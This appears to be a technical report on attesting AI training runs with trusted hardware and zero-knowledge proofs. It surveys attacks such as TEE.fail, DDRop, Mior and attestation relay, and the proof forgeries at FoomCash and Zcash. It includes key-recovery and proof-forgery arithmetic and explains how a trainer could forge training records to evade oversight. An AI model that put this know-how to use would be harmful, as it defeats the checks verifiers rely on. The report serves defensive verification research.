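The team recovered a disk-encryption key, but from a test machine they had modified to pause while the key was exposed. AMD has issued microcode against Skyfall and planned to send server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

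Other leaks reveal only which parts of memory a program uses, and when. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to a paper showing that a malicious host can infer secrets from these patterns on TDX, and leaves the remedy to the software inside the virtual machine. AMD considers the techniques already known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against. A training program that signs records of its run would therefore need signing code whose memory accesses do not depend on the key.

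### Encryption that repeats itself

A server's main memory sits in modules outside the processor, so the owner can place a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. Memory encryption is meant to make the observed traffic useless, but Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose an observer knows that a program has stored a 0 at some address and sees the ciphertext. Whenever that ciphertext reappears at that address, the observer knows the value is 0 again without decrypting anything.

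Researchers published three interposer attacks in autumn 2025. WireTap recorded memory traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported. Battering RAM used a device costing less than $50 to alter the traffic, and broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on DDR5, the newer type that current servers use.

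Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had all its security updates. They needed to observe only one signature, because of how the signature scheme, ECDSA, works. A signature on a message with hash z contains two public numbers, r and s:

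s = (z + rd) / k

Here d is the private key, k is a secret number used only once, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who learns k can solve for the key:

d = (sk − z) / r

With a prime of 13, for example, let z = 5, r = 3, d = 4 and k = 2. Then s is 17/2, which equals 2 modulo 13. Someone who knows k can recover d by calculating (2 × 2 − 5)/3, which equals 4 modulo 13.

The signing program processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. The interposer shows only ciphertext, but repeated ciphertexts reveal which entries the program picked, and therefore k.

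AMD's newest server chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. It is meant to counter software attacks that exploit repeated ciphertext, such as *Heracles* (2025), in which the hypervisor moves a virtual machine's encrypted memory from place to place and learns from how it is re-encrypted. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone who reads the memory connection directly, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with the feature on.

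That result directly threatens signed records of training runs. A trainer could run the declared program, let AMD's hardware issue a genuine quote, and then steal the key the program uses to sign its records.

No update will fix the underlying weakness in current chips. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the processor's memory encryption. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, which The Hacker News (2025) described as likely to be expensive. The Hacker News also found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

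### What a stolen key can vouch for

Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine-specific key that certifies an Intel server's quote-signing key. Anyone who holds it can certify their own quote-signing key and sign any quote on any computer, including one with no trusted execution environment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

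A trainer with such a key could attest to a training run that never happened. It would generate a signing key, put the hash of the public key in a forged quote next to the measurement of the declared program, and sign a complete chain of records. The checkpoints in those records could come from a different program or different data. Every signature and hash would be valid, so the verifier could detect the fraud only with other evidence, such as the results of repeating some training steps.

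A verifier could notice if one machine's key signed the attestations for all 2,048 servers in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but a trainer could steal more keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. If every machine took that long, stealing a key from every server with one interposer would take about three weeks. Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

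A stolen CPU key also undermines GPU attestation, even if the GPU's own key remains secret. If the GPU's checker runs in a fake virtual machine, its result cannot be trusted. Checking the GPU's report directly does not solve the problem, because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. This applies to the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

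A fake virtual machine can therefore pass the verifier's random number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues did this with a GPU in a different computer and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection. If the verifier required reports from 16,384 different GPUs, they would show only that the trainer had access to that many genuine GPUs, not that those GPUs did the training.

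### Memory that is encrypted but out of date

Encryption alone does not guarantee freshness, which means that the processor reads back the latest data it wrote. Intel's older SGX chips for PCs ensured freshness with a tree of counters, similar to a Merkle tree, whose root stayed inside the processor. Checking the tree slowed memory access, and those chips could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel's server chips can encrypt up to a terabyte, but they no longer use the tree.

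In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap with an interposer built from $159 of parts. The interposer makes a DDR5 memory module ignore selected writes without alerting the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as current.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to take control of the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left in that memory. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any part of the server's memory, including where TDX stores launch measurements.

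This makes cheating particularly simple for a dishonest trainer, who could start a virtual machine with an altered training program and overwrite the measurement with that of the declared program. Intel's software would then sign the false measurement with a genuine key. Because no key has been stolen, cancelling certificates would not help unless Intel also cancelled those of honest machines.

DDRop could also put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. This attack required TDX's default mode, but the forged measurement also worked in the stricter optional mode, cryptographic integrity. DDRop also affects SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, although De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation only on TDX.

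The attacker must already control the host's software and needs brief physical access to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read it. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it. A complete fix would have to restore freshness, which probably requires new hardware.

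### Start-up under the host's control

Some attacks on AMD's chips need no interposer. SEV-SNP records the owner of each page of memory in the Reverse Map Table, which stops the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential virtual machine. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts, and the table's protections are not fully in place until it finishes.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a single write to the table during this period could break SEV-SNP on all three generations that support it, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. Two later attacks from ETH Zurich misdirect data inside the chip. AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which the host's firmware helps configure. Tom's Hardware reported that the first attack, Fabricked, succeeded every time and could forge attestation reports. AMD published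 a security bulletin on the flaw in April 2026.

The second attack, *Mior* (2026), works on chips with the fix for Fabricked. It redirects the security processor's writes from main memory to a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. The security processor appears to check the writes by reading them back, and the device returns the expected values. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains empty.

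The Hacker News reported that the hypervisor could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so AMD's hardware signed reports that described the wrong software. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team tried Mior on only one Zen 5 processor but believes that Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

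Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's design is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls both, so AMD treats Mior as a flaw to repair. AMD has released firmware dated 12 August for the security processor and plans to send server makers the remaining update in December.

After a repair like this, a verifier must check that the trainer installed it. AMD derives the key that signs its reports from the firmware version and a secret seed in the chip, so an old version should not be able to sign as a new one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server chip, using software alone. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, including one that the chip has never run. Updating the firmware afterwards does not help, because the seed is part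 of the hardware.

### The right evidence from the wrong machine

Even an unforged quote shows only that a genuine machine with the measured software exists. The verifier also needs to know that it is talking to that machine. Attested TLS is meant to confirm this by adding attestation evidence to TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections.

In a relay attack, a malicious server opens its own connection to a genuine protected machine, obtains attestation evidence and presents it to the client. The client finds the evidence valid and sends its secrets to the malicious server. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this attack and proposed including a fingerprint of the connection's key in the evidence.

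A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has since tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the problem affects Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An attacker must be able to redirect the client's connection but does not have to break the genuine machine.

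Researchers have proposed fixes, but there is no settled standard. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, attest the temporary key that the server creates for each connection and block outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proposes that a trustworthy organisation confirm that the machine belongs to it and that outsiders cannot physically attack it. *TEE Anchor* also presents a more optimistic view of existing methods, in which relay attacks should fail if attestation takes place after the TLS connection is set up. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a standard, using formal verification to check the protocol mathematically.

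Relay attacks would do less damage to a signed training record than to a private conversation. The quote ties the record's signing key to the measured program, so a relay cannot sign false records. The danger is greater when the training data belongs to someone else, because its owner might check a genuine machine and then send the data, or its decryption key, to an unprotected one.

### What Intel and AMD leave outside their protection

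Intel and AMD fix many of the flaws that software attacks exploit, but neither promises to protect against attacks on the memory hardware. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because these attacks are out of scope. It took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* on attacks that, like Battering RAM, make two addresses lead to the same memory.

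| Attack | Access needed | Hardware or service affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Software on the machine | Intel SGX | Microcode and new keys |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Microcode released, with further firmware planned for November 2026 |
| WireTap | Physical access and control of the host | Intel SGX with DDR4 | None planned |
| Battering RAM | Physical access and control of the host | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | None planned |
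| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | None planned |
| DDRop | Brief physical access and control of the host | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Probably needs new hardware |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a PCIe device | AMD SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 5 | Firmware released, with more planned for December 2026 |
| Attested TLS relay | Ability to redirect a connection | Meta's Private Processing, Contrast | Proposals only |

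The companies' position makes sense if a cloud provider guards its buildings and its customers trust it to do so. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use trusted hardware so that their users don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that even a well-run data centre has technicians and suppliers, and that a government might demand access. A trainer that owns its servers can open them without anyone else's help.

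Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying processors' locations or keeping a list of approved chips, and accepting quotes only from processors known to be in a secure place. This would make a key stolen from an unapproved machine useless, but it would not repair the encryption.

### Attacks on the GPU itself

No published attack appears to have extracted the secret key fused into an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. TEE.fail instead used a valid report from an intact GPU. The interposers in these attacks would also be hard to use on an H100 or B200, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer.

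Researchers have had more success inducing memory errors on other NVIDIA GPUs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. University of Toronto researchers extended the attack to NVIDIA GPUs in 2025 with GPUHammer, demonstrated on the A6000 workstation card. A single flipped bit could reduce an image model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair small errors.

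In September 2026, Amir reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a new attack, GPUThor, had cast doubt on ECC as a defense against Rowhammer on workstation GPUs. These cards use a different type of memory from the H100 and B200, so the result does not show that frontier training hardware is vulnerable. An attacker would also need to run a program on the GPU, which in confidential mode normally serves only one virtual machine.

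If someone managed to flip bits on a data-centre GPU, they could change a model's weights during training while the attestation stayed valid. This method would be poorly suited to teaching a model the answers to a test, which takes coordinated changes to a great many weights. Sabotage would be easier, since one badly placed error can ruin a model.

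## How have deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware or on proofs fared?

Attested training has no practical record yet, but other systems have relied on trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs for years. Most are blockchains, which use them to keep transactions private or to stop people from forging money. Both technologies have failed in live systems. In the best-documented hardware failures, researchers obtained secrets and reported doing so. Thieves have taken more than $2 million by exploiting badly configured proof verifiers. Some flaws in both hardware and proof systems would have let an attacker cheat without leaving evidence, so the full losses are unknown.

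### Secret Network's master secret

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, without making their data public. Users encrypt their messages, and Intel SGX enclaves decrypt and process them on the machines of independent operators called validators. In 2022 every enclave held the same master secret, called the consensus seed. Phala, a similar network, pointed out that Secret Network's privacy therefore depended on its least secure machine.

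On 9 August 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed leftover data inside some Intel processors. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how Van Schaik and colleagues used it against Secret Network. They bought a PC with the flaw, registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions, and received the network's seed in encrypted form. They extracted the seed from their PC's enclave, which would have let them decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. They proved they had the seed by signing a message with a key derived from it, then destroyed their copy.

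Secret Network's developers learned of the attack in early October and stopped new machines from joining on 4 October, eight weeks after the flaw became public. On 2 November, an upgrade ejected the vulnerable machines and deleted their secrets. The network had no way to replace the seed, so the developers also began building one. A new seed protects only later data, so anyone who had saved the old seed could still read the old transactions.

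Secret Network (2022) estimated that the flaw affected less than 5% of its nodes. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and the developers traced nearly all the others to known, non-malicious operators. The developers were confident that no data had leaked. Van Schaik and colleagues were less sure, because an attacker could have used a healthy node to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without recording anything on the blockchain, and could have extracted the seed offline months later.

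Users' money was safe throughout because the network relied on SGX for privacy, not for correct balances. In training attestation, by contrast, the verifier relies on the hardware to establish that a computation took place correctly, so a broken enclave undermines that claim.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

Film studios use trusted hardware to stop its owners from copying films. The player has to decrypt a film so that the disc's buyer can watch it, but without revealing the keys to the owner of the PC. The original Blu-ray system, AACS, failed at this. Its licensing body revoked stolen keys, but hackers kept extracting new ones from software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware. According to a conference listing by the CCC, a German hacker association, playing Ultra HD discs on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD program and an Intel processor with SGX.

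Van Schaik and colleagues found that PowerDVD also accepted processors without current security updates. They used Foreshadow, the 2018 attack on SGX, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched PC. With that key, they could sign their own quotes and run CyberLink's program outside SGX. CyberLink's server could not detect this and sent them the keys for decrypting discs, which anyone could then use to play the discs without SGX.

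CyberLink could have refused to serve unpatched PCs, but many customers would then have had to update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers expected the company to keep accepting unpatched PCs, which would leave PowerDVD open to nearly every published SGX attack.

A trainer that owns its servers is in a similar position to the owner of the PC. It has unlimited time with the hardware, and the verifier can examine only what the hardware sends out.

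### Why patches and revocation lag

To repair a flaw in an Intel processor, several organisations have to act in turn:

1. Intel writes new microcode.
2. Computer makers add it to a BIOS update for each model.
3. Owners install the update and restart their machines.
4. Intel changes its attestation service so that machines without the update no longer count as up to date. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base.

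Van Schaik and colleagues studied six SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to release updates. Some computer models got a fix before the flaw became public, others got one several months later, and some never did. Intel also leaves time between publishing a fix and requiring it, so that honest owners do not suddenly fail attestation. During that time, an attacker can use a known flaw on a machine that still passes attestation.

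Intel learned of the ÆPIC Leak flaw in December 2021 but originally planned to require the fix from 7 March 2023, 15 months later. It brought the date forward to 29 November 2022, although sgx.fail noted that some popular servers and desktops would remain vulnerable until January. Rather than wait for Intel, Secret Network's developers cancelled their own access to its attestation service, blocking every new machine, whether vulnerable or not.

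A frontier trainer could install updates more easily than a film viewer could, because its runs already stop often for hardware faults. But the verifier would need to decide in advance how old a machine's firmware may be. A strict rule could halt a run while the trainer waits for a BIOS update, and a loose one would repeat PowerDVD's mistake of accepting outdated firmware.

A stolen key can't be revoked until someone discovers the theft, and revoking it is not always enough. Chuang and colleagues used their memory interposer to take Secret Network's master key directly from a node's enclave, without stealing the machine's attestation key.

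Intel has designed a way for owners to replace a machine's identity, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The server's operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. A factory reset of SGX creates a new identifier, so the old endorsement lapses and quotes forged under the old identity fail the check. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a network that uses trusted hardware, the specification existed in 2026 but Intel had not yet released the tools.

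None of these measures makes old evidence trustworthy again. Suppose a trainer finishes an attested run in March, and in September the verifier learns that someone could have stolen the keys of the servers used. Cancelling the keys stops new forgeries, but the verifier cannot tell whether the March record is genuine. The trainer would have to repeat the run on repaired hardware or let the verifier replay some of its steps from saved checkpoints. If the verifier instead discovers a flaw in a proof system, an honest trainer that kept its data and checkpoints can prove the same run again with the corrected equations, but it has to redo all the computation for the proof.

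### Blockchains that stopped trusting quotes alone

In autumn 2025, WireTap used a stolen SGX attestation key against four blockchain networks (Phala, Secret Network, Crust and IntegriTEE). SecurityWeek reported that forged quotes yielded the keys to encrypted contract data on Phala and Secret Network. Crust's case is the closest to a forged training run, because Crust pays operators to store files and an operator with a forged quote could claim payment for files it had not stored.

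Secret Network said the researchers had attacked only its test network. Before they published, it had temporarily stopped admitting new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted nodes and replaced its seed. It later planned to admit other nodes by vote, but to require no vote for those running in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which can sign a statement that a machine is in its data centres.

Phala (2025) also reported no harm, because a restricted group of nodes held its master key. On 30 September it announced that it would replace SGX with Intel TDX and NVIDIA confidential computing, and described TDX as hardened against attacks on the memory connection. Four weeks later, the TEE.fail researchers published their attack on TDX. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with unprotected AI software that relied on dstack, Phala's tool for running applications in confidential virtual machines.

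TEE.fail's other main target was BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever chooses the transactions in a block can see trades before they take effect and can frontrun them, for example by buying just before a large purchase raises the price and then selling at a profit. BuilderNet uses TDX to stop its operators from doing this. Chuang and colleagues report that BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month, and they showed that a dishonest operator with physical access could extract its secrets and frontrun users undetected.

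Flashbots, the research company behind BuilderNet, replied that the attack worked only on an instance in a laboratory. Operators of the live system must use approved cloud providers and listed network addresses, so a forged quote alone would not get an attacker in. Flashbots concluded that it did not need to change anything. Its defence relies on keeping potential attackers away from the machines and does not stop the attack on TDX itself.

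*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the two attacks either already had similar restrictions or added them afterwards. None still planned to admit anyone with a valid quote. The Hacker News reported after WireTap that Intel advised keeping servers in secure premises and using cloud providers with independent physical security.

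Several projects also shared a weakness because they relied on the same company, Automata, to check Intel quotes. Automata's software checks these quotes on 11 blockchains, and a forged quote passed Automata's check on a test network. Some of the projects had extra controls, but any that relied on the quote alone were exposed to the same forgery.

Operators can sometimes cheat without breaking the hardware. Researchers found that Phala, Secret Network and a third network, Ten, were vulnerable to cloning, in which an operator runs several copies of an enclave that should exist only once. Restarting a training run several times from one checkpoint would be a similar way to cheat.

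### Signal, Apple and WhatsApp

Some widely used services have not suffered a known large loss. Signal uses SGX to find which of a user's contacts are on Signal without learning who the contacts are. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the servers' software for outsiders to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers running published software. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features on users' messages inside AMD and NVIDIA trusted hardware.

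The companies behind these services decide where the machines are and who can reach them, so a stranger cannot join with a tampered server, as one could in Secret Network. This probably prevents many attacks. It protects users less if the company itself is the adversary, because they would have little chance of finding out about a stolen key.

A service with a clean record can still have flaws. WhatsApp's Private Processing, for example, is open to relay attacks. *TeeRex* (2020), which names Signal among the users of SGX, points out that SGX cannot protect a program from memory bugs in its own code. Publishing the code, as Apple does, lets others look for such bugs but does not ensure that anyone will.

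### Two counterfeiting flaws in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that launched in 2016. Its shielded payments hide the amounts and the people involved. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each payment is valid, so a false proof could create money, and the payment's privacy would hide the forgery.

In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company developing Zcash, discovered that the Zcash setup ceremony had published some unnecessary values. Anyone who understood their significance could have used them to forge proofs and create unlimited coins. The error was in the published description of the proof system, so a programmer who followed it carefully would have reproduced the flaw. The company kept the discovery secret and removed the flaw nearly eight months later, in October 2018, by moving to a different proof system. It told the public in February 2019 and said it had found no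 evidence of counterfeiting.

The second flaw, which lasted longer, affected the Orchard pool, a set of shielded accounts that Zcash introduced in May 2022. The programmers had left out an equation that fixed which point the prover had to use in a step that multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that a prover could enter false values and still pass the multiplication check.

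The missing equation let an attacker spend the same money repeatedly. When someone spends a Zcash note, the digital equivalent of a banknote, the payment reveals a unique tag, and the network rejects any later payment with the same tag. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), the flaw let an attacker produce a different tag for the same note each time, and nobody could distinguish these tags from genuine ones. An attacker who had learned a note's private details could also have used the flaw to steal the note.

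Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired to look for such flaws, found this one on 29 May 2026, after leading cryptographers had missed it in years of review. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before, to review the circuit, the system of equations behind the proof. With the model's help, he wrote a working exploit and tested it on a private copy of the network.

The developers fixed the flaw quickly once they knew about it. The Defiant reported that an emergency update switched off Orchard payments on 2 June and another restored them with a corrected circuit the next day. Zcash replaced the Orchard pool on 28 July. The price of ZEC, its currency, had fallen by more than half after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

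Orchard held about 4.5 million ZEC, or 27% of the total supply, when the flaw was discovered, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). At the late-July price of about $475, that was worth $2.1 billion. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, because few people had the skill to find it, but they acknowledge that cryptography alone cannot rule this out.

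Zcash did have a second safeguard, called the turnstile. The amounts entering and leaving a pool are public, and the network does not allow more to leave than has entered, so a counterfeiter could not inflate the total supply without limit. But the turnstile does not identify counterfeit coins, so they can still leave the pool. Suppose users put 100 coins into a pool and an attacker forges 30 more. If the attacker withdraws 30 first, honest users can withdraw only 70, and those who try to withdraw last lose the other 30. The investment company Galaxy was therefore too optimistic when it described any counterfeit coins as permanently quarantined in the old pool.

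Zcash's developers also wanted stronger evidence that the corrected circuit was sound. In a one-week audit, zkSecurity, a company that audits zero-knowledge software, wrote a first version of a computer-checked proof that the whole Orchard circuit matches Zcash's specification. It said this gave high confidence in the circuit but warned that finding no problem in an area did not guarantee that none existed. A similar check of a training proof would need an exact specification of the training procedure, including every rounding rule, and the verifier would have to agree that it was the right one.

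### Verifiers that accepted false proofs

Two smaller privacy systems failed because their verifiers accepted almost anything. Both used Groth16, a proof system with very short proofs. Leaving out the elliptic curves, a Groth16 verifier checks this equation:

A × B = α × β + L × γ + C × δ

The prover supplies A, B and C. The setup fixes α, β, γ and δ, and the verifier calculates L from the public claim. Normally γ and δ differ, which stops a cheating prover from using C to cancel L. But in FoomCash, a private payment system, they were equal. The last two terms then became (L + C) × δ, which an attacker could make zero by choosing C = −L. With A = α and B = β, the equation held for any claim, including a false claim to someone else's money.

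Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported that attackers forged proofs in a loop to take $2.26 million from FoomCash, whose verifier had been faulty since launch. Friendly hackers recovered about $1.84 million, according to crypto.jobs' *Foom Cash Exploit Highlights Critical Need for Zero-Knowledge Protocol Security Expertise* (2026). Another system, Veil Cash, lost its funds through the same mistake. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* describes the Veil theft, in February 2026, as the first known case of malicious hackers exploiting a live system of this kind.

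Auditors found a similar weakness in Dusk Network, a blockchain whose currency was worth about $60 million in total, before any known theft. The prover sent four numbers that described the equations being proved, and the verifier used them without checking them against its own trusted commitments. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) explains that a prover could choose the numbers to make any false statement pass, and so create unlimited currency.

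Training attestation would probably need more general software, such as the zkVM that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. But Rekt News' *Default Settings* (2026) reports that OtterSec found the same kind of flaw in six zkVMs: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each used Fiat–Shamir hashing to generate its random challenges but left some values that affected the final check out of the hash. A prover could therefore learn the challenge first and choose those values afterwards, like someone who cheats Freivalds' check by knowing the random vector in advance.

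In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail even when the hashing is done correctly. They attacked a standard way of proving layered computations, based on GKR, a protocol that uses sumcheck. They were able to prove a false result for a specially designed program, which contained the hash function and so could calculate the verifier's challenge. They also showed how to alter an ordinary program so that it gave the same results but allowed a false proof.

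This attack requires the attacker to influence the program, so it does not make every Fiat–Shamir proof unsafe. But in training attestation, the trainer usually writes the program. A verifier would have to either inspect the program for hidden structure, as well as check that it trains the model correctly, or use a proof system that the attack does not affect.

Missing equations are a more common danger than attacks of this sort. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues analysed 141 vulnerabilities in software for short zero-knowledge proofs and found that circuits with too few equations were a leading cause. Proofs of training would add many new equations for gradients, optimisers and rounding, and far fewer people would have reviewed them than reviewed Orchard.

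### What a clean record is worth

An attacker's opportunities depended on the design of each system and on who held the machines.

| System | Who could attempt the attack | Known loss | Second safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Network, 2022 | Anyone who joined with a vulnerable PC | Researchers obtained the master secret | Correct balances did not depend on SGX |
| PowerDVD | The owner of an unpatched PC | Researchers obtained disc keys | None that stopped the attack |
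| BuilderNet, 2025 | An approved operator with physical access | None | Approved clouds and a list of addresses |
| Zcash Orchard, 2026 | Anyone who found the flaw | None | Limit on withdrawals from the pool |
| FoomCash, 2026 | Anyone who found the flaw | $2.26 million, mostly recovered | None that stopped the attack |

The first two rows are the closest match for a trainer with its own data centre. BuilderNet's defence would not help in that case, because it depends on a cloud company keeping the operator away from the hardware. Proofs don't depend on who holds the machines, but a trainer could exploit a faulty verifier just by sending it a file.

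A larger reward gives attackers more reason to forge a proof or attestation, and about $2 million was enough to motivate the FoomCash attackers. A $1,000 interposer would be a trivial expense for a $100 million training run, and a government that wanted to evade a treaty could spend far more. AI is also reducing the skill needed to find flaws. Before the discovery in Orchard, Shielded Labs, which had hired Hornby, reported that another researcher had used AI to find a critical flaw in Zcash's main software that had gone unnoticed for nearly six years.

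The absence of a known loss is good evidence of safety only if someone would probably have noticed a loss. Let o be the odds, before looking at the record, that someone has exploited a flaw, and q the chance that an exploit would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the odds become:

o × (1 − q)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deployed system has been exploited. If 90% of exploits would come to light, the absence of any known exploit lowers that chance to about 1%. If only 5% would come to light, the chance is still about 9.5%.

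The FoomCash theft was easy to detect because the money visibly disappeared. It was hard to detect abuse of Orchard, where counterfeit coins looked the same as real ones, or of Secret Network, where someone could have copied the seed and read old transactions in private. A forged training record would also be hard to detect because it would take nothing from anyone's account. It could remain undiscovered for years unless the verifier had another way to check the run, such as repeating some of its steps.

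## Whom must the verifier trust, and against which adversary?

Chip makers built confidential computing for customers who rent a machine and distrust its owner. In training attestation, the party under suspicion may own the machines and employ the guards, while the verifier sees only what the machines send out.

A cloud company has good reason to stop its technicians from tampering with servers, because it could lose customers after a theft. But a trainer that wants to forge the record of a run would order the tampering itself. The verifier therefore has most reason to fear the memory interposers that Intel leaves out of scope.

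When the host is the trainer, the verifier mainly needs assurance that the measured program ran unaltered. Hiding the data and weights from the host achieves nothing in this case.

If the trainer rents from an independent cloud company, most of the reversal disappears. The trainer chooses the software but has no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company has little reason to help it cheat. The verifier still has to check how independent the company is, since Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have invested billions of dollars in AI developers that rent their machines.

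### When forgery pays

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats the trainer as a "covert adversary", which breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Suppose such a trainer would gain G from a forgery, lose L if caught, and spend C on the attack. If p is the chance of being caught, forgery pays on average when:

(1 − p)G − pL > C

Interposers are so cheap that C, the cost of the attack, hardly matters to a large developer. Forgery is then not worthwhile if the chance of detection, p, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from forgery and L is the loss if caught. If a company would gain $10 million and risk $1 billion in fines and lost business, a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a state expects an advantage worth $10 billion and sanctions worth $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 91%. The same attestation could therefore satisfy a regulator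 but be of little use to a rival government.

### Five cases

A customer renting GPUs faces the kind of adversary chip makers had in mind, likely a dishonest technician or an intruder who controls the host's software, with a modest budget and limited time before someone notices. The customer has usually decided to trust the chip maker by choosing its chips, although a foreign customer may worry about orders from the maker's government. The data and weights must stay secret from the host, and one successful attack could expose a model that cost $100 million to train. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because it hides the data only from the verifier, and the host's machine must process the data to produce the proof.

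A compute marketplace connects buyers with GPU owners they do not know. The seller has physical access to the hardware and unlimited time. Its budget may be small, but an interposer soon pays for itself if the seller can bill for work it never did. The seller has no power over the chip maker, but this attack does not require any. A stolen key also works for later jobs, so the losses grow until someone discovers the theft. Proofs are too expensive for this market. If proving costs 400 to 1,000 times as much as training, the proof for a $1,000 job costs $400,000 to $1 million. A buyer using public data can instead re-run a few randomly chosen steps, known as a replay check, and refuse to pay if the results differ. A buyer with secret data is better off with confidential GPUs in a data centre guarded by someone other than the seller.

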